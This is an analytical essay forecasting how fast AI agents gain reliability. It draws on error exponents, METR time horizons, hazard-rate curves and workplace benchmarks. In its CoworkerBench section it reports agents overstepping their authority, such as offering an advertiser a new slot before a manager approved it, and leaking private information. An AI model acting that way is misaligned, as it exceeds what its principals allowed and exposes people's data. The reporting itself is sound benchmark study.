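The trend since then is harder to explain if RL gave large gains for little compute only briefly. Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks this down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and each company's progress was roughly linear before and after. Nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later.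 If RL had stopped producing gains once it required a lot of compute, OpenAI's progress should have slowed again by now, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

The gains may be uneven, however. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not aimed their RL at settings like that.

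RL also makes it harder to infer compute from hardware. To estimate costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in RL as in pretraining. An outsider who counts chips and assumes pretraining speeds will overestimate the training compute of a model with a lot of RL.

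### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress adds to effective compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor a each year, effective compute grows by g × a, and the pace becomes

pace = α × (log10(g) + log10(a))

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe how AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress. In the example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It estimates from the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The algorithmic gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3x. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold, with a factor of 3 from compute and about 3.3 from algorithms.

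Outsiders have to infer a from public models. The published estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict standard collections of text equally well halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8x improvement a year, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months per halving, or roughly 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The estimate measures progress in pretraining loss before reasoning models existed.

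*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. It places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Because the scale is based on benchmark scores, it captures improvements after pretraining that a measure of loss would miss.

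The disputed estimates of **16x to 60x a year** describe catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls once some model has reached it. A developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models, which a developer at the frontier cannot do. Later models may also have seen more of the test questions, or their developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks. Reasoning training adds to the measured gain but isn't counted in pretraining compute. Catch-up rates are relevant to how soon a small, cheap model will match today's reliability, but they are a poor guide to how soon the best models will gain another nine.

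The table gives the pace for each value of a, at α = 0.185, with compute growing 3x or 5x a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Nines per year at g = 3 | Nines per year at g = 5 | Years per nine at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| 3x | 0.18 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 6x | 0.23 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 16x | 0.31 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 60x | 0.42 | 0.46 | 2.2 |

If training compute grows 5x a year (g = 5) and algorithmic efficiency improves 6x (a = 6), algorithms contribute slightly more than compute. The exponents from the Apple benchmarks range from 0.13 to 0.37, which gives 0.19 to 0.55 nines a year.

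The estimate of a, the growth factor for algorithms, depends on the estimate of g, the growth factor for compute, because researchers infer a by comparing how capable models are with how much compute they are thought to have used. If recent compute estimates are too high, as Kaplan says, then algorithms account for more of the gains in capability. For example, effective compute grows 30x a year whether compute grows 5x and algorithms improve 6x, or compute grows 3x and algorithms improve 10x. Kaplan also thinks algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. His disclosure therefore lowers g but not necessarily the overall pace, though the split matters a great deal if compute growth slows and algorithmic progress does not.

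Some algorithms work better at larger scale. In Davidson's made-up example, "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might save a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. An advantage that grows with compute makes the error curve steeper, contrary to the view of Ord and of Hestness and colleagues that better methods change only the constant. In this example, it would raise an exponent of 0.185 only to about 0.21.

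The historical average of 3x a year includes gains from two changes that can't be repeated, both described in the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One is the switch from LSTM networks to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. The other is a correction in 2022, when developers learned from DeepMind's Chinchilla study that they had been making models too large for the amount of data. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the experiments behind the essay tested only six changes and left out many newer ones, including those in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The reply's list of newer changes shows that developers kept finding things to change after 2022, but not how much compute each change saved.

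### Average gains and rare failures

All of these estimates measure average performance, either on ordinary text or on benchmarks where models still make many mistakes. The later nines depend on the cases that remain after a model gets nearly everything right, and nobody has measured *a* separately for those cases.

Recent data show that pretraining loss and capability can improve at very different rates. OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that since early 2026 the loss had been falling about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. Measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers have not agreed on why. With o3, capability rose but the loss did not change. This gives some reason to expect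 that failures on rare cases, a third measure, will also improve at a different rate.

RL could help more than pretraining here, because it rewards success on the whole task instead of accurate prediction of each token. But it can only reward success on tasks that developers include and can check. A million training tasks would contain about 100 examples of a situation that arises once in 10,000 tasks, but none of a situation that nobody thought to include.

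Reliability gains can slow over several years if better algorithms help less with rare cases than with ordinary ones. Suppose a model fails on 10% of its tasks, with nine percentage points from ordinary cases and one from rare cases. Algorithms improve 6x a year for ordinary cases but not at all for rare ones, while compute grows 5x a year and α is 0.185 for both. At first the rare cases have little effect, and the model gains 0.26 nines a year. After ten years they account for three quarters of the remaining failures, and the gain has fallen to 0.16 nines a year. The model has reached 3.2 nines, compared with 3.7 if algorithms had helped equally everywhere. Its annual gain will keep falling towards the 0.13 nines that compute alone provides.

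## The pace implied by the growth of task lengths

The growth of task lengths provides a second way to estimate the pace, without an error exponent or a figure for training compute. AI models have been completing increasingly long tasks, and a model that can handle longer tasks should fail less often on short ones. If success declines with task length in a regular way, the growth in task length determines how many nines models gain each year.

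### METR's time horizon

The data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

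METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the time their successful attempts took as a task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt a success or failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

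The estimate for any one model is rough. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of the original paper's main authors later wrote in a METR note that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The growth rate is better known, because the horizons of successive models span several orders of magnitude.

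| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3x |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9x |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | 3.6 months | 10x |

METR changed its tasks between these estimates because models were becoming too capable for the existing ones to measure well. Most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the January update added longer ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set.

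*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies on reporting by The Information.

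The update also added more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore best read as applying to work with checkable answers.

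### From doubling times to nines

To get from task length to reliability, one needs to know how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's data fit a constant hazard rate, where the hazard rate is the chance of a fatal mistake per unit of task length, given no such mistake so far. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. One reason to expect such a curve is that a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any one step fails the task.

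Under this model, the success rate reaches 99% when t is about 1/70 of h, and 99.9% when it is about 1/700. An agent that completes half of all 70-hour tasks would complete 99% of one-hour tasks. To complete 99.9% of them, it would need a 50% horizon of 700 hours. Each further nine on a fixed task therefore requires a horizon ten times as long, which is 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, each nine takes 23 months, or about two years.

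In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^K)

With K = 1, this is Ord's model. With K below 1, success falls more slowly on long tasks and more quickly on short ones, as if the hazard rate declined during the task. Hamilton's estimates of K were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, though *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9 and the figure for humans as about 0.37. Ord accepted the result and gave up the constant hazard rate as a description of the data.

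The pace follows in three steps. When failures are rare, the error rate under the Weibull curve is approximately

error = 0.69 × (t/h)^K

Doubling h divides the error by 2^K, which adds K × log10(2), or 0.301 × K, nines. With a doubling time of d months there are 12/d doublings a year, so

pace = K × 0.301 × 12/d

The formula no longer includes task length, so under this model one-minute and one-hour tasks gain nines at the same speed once failures are rare. At lower success rates the gains are somewhat smaller, as they are under the law fitted to Apple's benchmarks.

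METR's logistic curve leads to the same formula, with its slope in place of K. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope is about 0.6 natural log-odds per doubling of task length. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.87, on the same scale as K.

| Doubling time | K = 1 (constant hazard) | 0.87 (METR's logistic curve) | K = 0.6 (Weibull) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.52 nines a year | 0.45 | 0.31 |
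| 4.3 months | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 3.6 months | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

All nine figures are higher than the 0.22 to 0.27 nines a year implied by the median exponent from Apple's benchmarks when compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve three- to sixfold. The ratio between horizons at different success rates provides a rough check on K. Kwa and West's team found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant hazard would make the ratio 3.1, and a Weibull curve with K = 0.6 would make it 6.6, so the observed ratio fits a K of about 0.7.

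### The horizon elasticity

The time-horizon trend combines the effects of more compute and better algorithms. To separate them, researchers need models that share the same algorithms and differ only in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses two model families of this kind, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to support its model of how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. Within each family, the models differ in size but little in training methods or data quality.

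They wanted to estimate the horizon elasticity, the percentage rise in time horizon per one percent rise in training compute, with algorithms held fixed. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Compute explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for these starting levels.

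The largest models did worse than a straight line would predict, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which left the big ones with too little data for their size. Frontier developers have probably kept data and model size in better balance. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, calculated with the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. The share of variation explained rose to 95%, and the elasticity was 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

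Some of the flattening remained after the correction. A curve whose slope declines as compute grows explained 97% of the variation, which the team regards as weak evidence that the elasticity falls at larger scales. The data cover about four orders of magnitude but only two families of models, and the team does not consider them decisive.

Combined with the Weibull curve, the elasticity gives an error exponent. If the horizon grows as C^0.454 and errors fall as the horizon to the power K, then

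α = 0.454 × K

The exponent is 0.45 with K = 1 and 0.27 with K = 0.6. The higher value exceeds all twelve exponents from Apple's benchmarks, and the lower one equals the third-highest, for SciQ. Adding a nine would take 160 times as much compute at 0.45 and about 4,700 times as much at 0.27. With compute growing fivefold a year and no better algorithms, reliability would improve by 0.32 nines a year at the higher exponent and 0.19 at the lower.

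Whitfill and colleagues also used the elasticity to estimate algorithmic progress. Their starting point is that

horizon growth = elasticity × (compute growth + algorithmic progress)

with all growth rates in logarithms. They knew how fast horizons and compute had grown, so they could solve for the remaining term. The answer was 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x.

Compute grows 5x a year and algorithms contribute another 3.5x, so effective compute grows 17.5x a year, or 1.24 orders of magnitude. With K = 1, multiplying by 0.454 gives **0.56 nines a year**. Task lengths then double every 6.4 months, close to METR's original seven. But the 3.5x comes from the horizon trend itself, so this agreement is partly circular and doesn't independently confirm the pace.

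### Why the latest trend is faster

The latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies 1.0 nines a year with K = 1, almost twice what the elasticity predicts. Changing K would not change this ratio, because K multiplies both figures. With K = 0.6, they become 0.60 and 0.34. If the elasticity is 0.454 and compute grows 5x a year, algorithms would have to improve about 32x a year to match the latest trend. If compute has grown only 3x a year, they would have to improve about 54x a year.

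Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably a large part of the explanation. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 came out in 2024, before developers used RL on a large scale to train models to reason and carry out long tasks, so an elasticity measured on those models may not hold for newer ones. RL also works best where a program can check the answer, and METR's main tasks have automatic scorers. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

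*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the January update, also attributes the faster growth to RL and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. METR's November figure implies the same tenfold growth per year, so growth had not slowed by then.

AI systems may also be speeding up the research behind new models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3x to 3x and notes that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. A doubling would be about enough to raise 0.56 nines a year to 1.0, but it doesn't apply neatly to that figure because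 horizons were already growing faster than the seven-month trend during METR's comparison period. The estimate also covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The elasticity used here could be too low. With effective compute growing 17.5x a year, an elasticity of 0.81 would explain the latest trend without any change in algorithmic progress. But the flattening in Whitfill's data suggests a lower elasticity for large models, so this explanation seems less likely than RL.

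If RL on checkable tasks explains the faster pace, the rate of 0.6 to 1.0 nines a year applies to programming and similar work, while other work may be closer to the older rate of 0.3 to 0.5. If AI-assisted research explains it, the gains could be broader and would depend less on the growth of training compute.

### How reliable the doubling time is

The pace formula uses the doubling time but not the horizons themselves, so it is less sensitive to several weaknesses in METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts. METR also leaves out failed attempts, and it used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without valid measurements.

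In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, carried these uncertainties through the calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace would change by at most about a tenth.

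An error that grows with task length could be more serious. If METR's stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The METR author's note raises a similar concern about the long tasks, most of which have no human timings. If METR has consistently over- or underestimated their lengths, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

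It is also unclear how far the trend applies to other work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The trends in these fields were similarly exponential. If a horizon is shorter by a constant factor, each level of reliability comes later, but the pace is the same.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is not constant. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research tasks, Naam estimates that METR-style 80% horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend suggests, which would mean a slower pace on real tasks.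 However, the METR-style horizons are reconstructed from Epoch AI's capability index, and four months is a short time to measure a growth rate. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would shorten the 80% horizon much as a wrong answer key lowers a benchmark score.

### The unmeasured 99% horizon

METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. According to the METR author's note, each range of lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

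METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. This is weaker support than it seems, because the same two-parameter logistic fit determines both of a model's horizons. Better results on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon by making the fitted curve less steep.

The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated horizon near 50% reliability, but a large effect near 99%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential decay and METR's logistic curve ranked models similarly on a set of mathematical programming problems and gave horizons of similar length. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the difference was too small to show which is right. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull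 curve can give a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the one from the logistic curve.

The next table applies the three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, roughly the figure that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Curve | Success on one-hour tasks | 99% horizon | Months until 99.9% on one-hour tasks |
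|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 94% | 10 minutes | 21 |
| METR's logistic curve (slope 0.87) | 90% | 3.7 minutes | 28 |
| Weibull, K = 0.6 | 86% | 37 seconds | 44 |

With these average slopes, the Weibull and logistic curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of six, a smaller gap than in Ord's comparison. But their projected dates for reaching three nines of reliability on one-hour tasks are still more than a year apart.

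All three curves are smooth, but METR's data may not follow a smooth curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve called a spline. Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The spline also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve of the paper's measures.

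The flat stretch makes time horizons at high reliability hard to estimate. Two of the three 99% horizons in the table fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If tasks in that range are about equally difficult, a small change in a model's success rate could move its 99% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. A forecast of reliability on tasks of a fixed length avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where a nearly level curve crosses 99%.

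Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and part of their analysis supports a steady pace. In their model, each AI system has an ability score, and the difference between its ability and a task's difficulty determines the odds of success. When rescaled, these scores almost exactly match METR's original horizons on a logarithmic scale, so ability has risen about as steadily as the horizons have. Within the model, a steady rise in ability multiplies the odds of failure on a given task by the same factor each year. At high reliability, this adds a constant number of nines a year, whatever the task's length in human time.

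The pace formula also assumes that the success curve moves towards longer tasks without changing shape. There is some support for this. A METR researcher found that giving all AI systems the same slope predicts held-out results better than fitting a slope for each, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. But most of those results come from tasks where failure is common, so a change in shape near 99% success could easily go unnoticed.

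### Hard tasks and falling hazards

A K below 1 suggests that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Zhao proves that METR's curves cannot establish this. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task but much higher in some tasks than in others. Agents fail early on the hazardous tasks, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from tasks with a low hazard rate. The average success rate then declines as it would if the hazard fell within each task. Such variation between tasks can produce any Weibull curve with K below 1, even if the hazard rises within each task.

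Repeated attempts show that tasks differ a great deal. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, a system's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in only about 60% if the attempts were independent.

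Zhao uses this agreement to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard were constant, the horizon at which four attempts all succeed would be four times shorter than the single-attempt horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found the four-attempt horizon only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a K of about 1.6 within tasks, so the hazard rises as a task goes on.

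That reading works only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's experiments contradict this. In one, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of simple arithmetic eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. A follow-up experiment traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The drop was even larger for gpt-oss-20b, a model from a second family. Data on completed tasks alone therefore cannot establish whether the hazard rises or falls within a task.

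The projection can be made without answering that question, but it depends on how much tasks differ. Imagine 100 tasks of equal length, each with a constant hazard rate. An agent fails 1% of the time on 90 of them and 90% of the time on the other ten, for an average error rate of 9.9%. If a better model halves every hazard rate, the easy tasks gain 0.30 nines each, but the average gains only 0.13 because the agent still fails most of the time on the hard tasks. By the fifth halving, failures on the hard tasks have become fairly rare, and that halving adds 0.29 nines to the average.

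If better models reduce the hazard on every task by the same factor, later progress on a fixed set of tasks like this one would be faster than K = 0.6 implies, and the pace would climb towards the constant-hazard figure. If training does not improve some of the tasks, failures on them would keep the overall error rate from falling below a certain level.

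## Whether measured reliability has kept that pace

The fitted error exponents imply a pace of 0.22 to 0.27 nines a year, and the growth of task lengths implies up to 1.0. Tests of successive models can check both estimates. The best-known such study found only small gains in reliability over two years of new models. However, its scores are not failure rates, and benchmarks that do report failure rates show faster but uneven progress.

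### The Princeton reliability scores

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The Princeton team first circulated the study in February 2026. It divides reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, each time it repeats a task.
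- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase their instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team tested them on GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require web browsing and file handling, and on τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. Further runs used rephrased instructions, altered data formats or randomly injected tool faults.

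Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), by study co-author Peter Kirgis, reports that agents became more likely to get the same result each time, though this improved more slowly than accuracy. Their steps and costs varied as much as before.

These scores do not translate into nines. The formula for consistent results is

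outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The table shows the score for an agent with the same success rate on every task.

| Success rate | Nines | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.996 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, and one that learns to succeed on half its attempts drops to zero. This may partly explain why small models often scored as well as large ones, or better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that large models have more ways to solve a task, so their results vary more.

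Outcome consistency also makes up only a ninth of the overall score. If an agent's success rate rose from 90% to 99% on every task, a gain of one nine, and nothing else changed, the overall score would rise by just 0.04. Robustness is a ratio of accuracies, so an agent that drops from 50% to 48% under altered conditions gets the same robustness score as one that drops from 99% to 95%, although the second agent fails five times as often as before.

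Rabanser and colleagues' scores are meant to capture differences between agents that average accuracy hides. For example, two agents may both have 60% accuracy, but one always fails the same 40% of tasks while the other fails at random. Users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves only with the first agent. The researchers do not present the scores as failure rates. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions, and they argue that nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for AI agents, or on the mix of tasks and conditions to assume.

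### Pace on two workplace benchmarks

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) reports success rates that do convert into nines. In the benchmark, an agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with other AI agents playing its colleagues. The 100 tasks are technically easy, such as updating a schedule, but the agent has to know whose approval it needs and what it may tell whom. Each task has five to six checks on average, and the agent must pass all of them.

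The best model, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passes 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it passes 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% all three times. In one task, it plays a television programming director who has to move an advertiser's show. It handles the whole day correctly in one run, but in the other two it offers the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager has approved it.

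The team also ran models from earlier in 2026 on the same tasks, which makes it possible to calculate a pace.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Single run | Nines | All three runs | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April | 20.3% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Astra 6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 68.2% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 28 May | 19.7% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 57.3% | 0.37 | 36% | 0.19 |

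GPT-5.5 fails 79.7% of single runs and Astra 6.2 fails 31.8%. The gain is log10(0.797/0.318), or 0.40 nines, in 208 days (0.57 years), which is **0.70 nines a year**. When success requires all three runs to succeed, the failure rate falls from 90% to 50%, a gain of 0.26 nines, or 0.45 a year. Anthropic's models gained 0.61 and 0.33 nines a year on these two measures, respectively.

These figures are rough. Taking opposite ends of the 95% intervals for the two OpenAI models gives a range of 0.46 to 0.95 nines a year on single runs. Progress was also uneven, as OpenAI's single-run score was still 21.0% in July but jumped to 50.0% in September. The language model used as the judge was lenient. In a check, human reviewers failed eight of the 73 runs it had passed. If it wrongly passed the same share of runs for both OpenAI models, the pace would be 0.56 nines a year.

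Barres and colleagues also kept only tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Astra 6.2 was among the four, but Astra 6.2's predecessor was, so the selection may have lowered the later score.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compares models on similar work. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and each model attempts every task 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3% of single runs and GPT-6 Astra, released about nine months later, on 58.3%, which is a gain of only 0.15 nines a year.

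Neither figure can be compared directly with the projections, because the projected pace is constant only when failures are rare. At lower success rates, the comparison has to use the underlying curves. The law fitted to Apple's benchmarks divides −ln(success rate) by a constant factor each year, while METR's logistic curve divides the odds of failure by a constant factor. The table starts each curve at the older model's score and extends it to the newer model's release date.

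| | CoworkerBench | Thinkingbox |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's score | 20.3% | 46.3% |
| Time between releases | 0.57 years | 0.73 years |
| Forecast from Apple's exponents (0.27 nines a year) | 33% | 61% |
| Forecast from METR's latest trend (0.87 nines a year) | 44% | 79% |
| Newer model's actual score | 68.2% | 58.3% |

Progress on CoworkerBench far exceeded both forecasts. Progress on Thinkingbox came close to the slower forecast but fell far short of the faster one. The best model in that study, Claude Opus 5, reached only 66.5%. A single benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress, even within office work.

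### Repeated failures on the same tasks

Thinkingbox also differs from the Princeton study on consistency. GPT-5.2 passed 11.8% of tasks on all 20 attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 46.9%, a much faster rise than in the single-attempt success rate. On the tasks that GPT-6 Astra did not always pass, it succeeded only about 21% of the time, so most of its failures were repeated failures on the same tasks.

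*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long software workflows, showed a similar pattern. Requiring success on all five attempts instead of one lowered the strongest models' scores by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, but lowered the score of the small model GPT-5.4 mini by 26.3 points. Agents are still often inconsistent on other tests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, and Astra 6.2 had mixed results on 34% of CoworkerBench tasks.

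The distinction matters for later nines because retries can help with random failures but do little for tasks the model nearly always gets wrong.

CoworkerBench shows that some kinds of failure also decline faster than others. Barres and colleagues used a language model to sort failures into three kinds: work left undone, overstepping (such as promising something without approval) and leaks of private information. They compared the three weakest configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning effort) with the three strongest.

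| Kind of failure | Reduction from weakest to strongest | Gain in nines | Astra 6.2's failures per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work left undone | 5.4-fold | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| Overstepping | 2.4-fold | 0.38 | 2.8 |
| Leaks | 1.7-fold | 0.23 | 2.5 |

This compares weak and strong models, but the team reports the same order of improvement over the year. More reasoning effort also mainly reduced unfinished work, by 38%. Its effects on overstepping and leaks were too small to distinguish from zero.

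If this continues, overall reliability will improve more slowly, because the kinds of failure that fall slowest will make up more of the total. Multiplying Astra 6.2's failure rates by the three factors gives a hypothetical weaker model with about 20.7 failures per 100 checks. Going from that to Astra's 7.1 is a gain of 0.46 nines. Another improvement by the same factors would reduce failures to 3.0 per 100 checks, a gain of only 0.38 nines, and half of the remaining failures would be leaks.

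Leaks may be related to general capability. Across 15 models, those with higher scores on Epoch AI's capability index tended to leak less, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). It was −0.63 without the four models used to select the tasks.

### Reliability within a long run

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested whether agents become less reliable as a task goes on. Nine models worked through chains of 2 to 32 steps, such as updating account balances or following links through a hidden network. Across 10,664 runs, success usually fell geometrically with the number of steps, as it would if every step carried the same risk of failure. Reliability per step rose with model size, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size explained about 13% of the variation. The models came from different developers and differed in much more than size, so this result does not provide an error exponent.

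Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concluded that the hazard rate rises during a task. The Weibull curve fitted to METR's data, with K around 0.6, had suggested that it falls.

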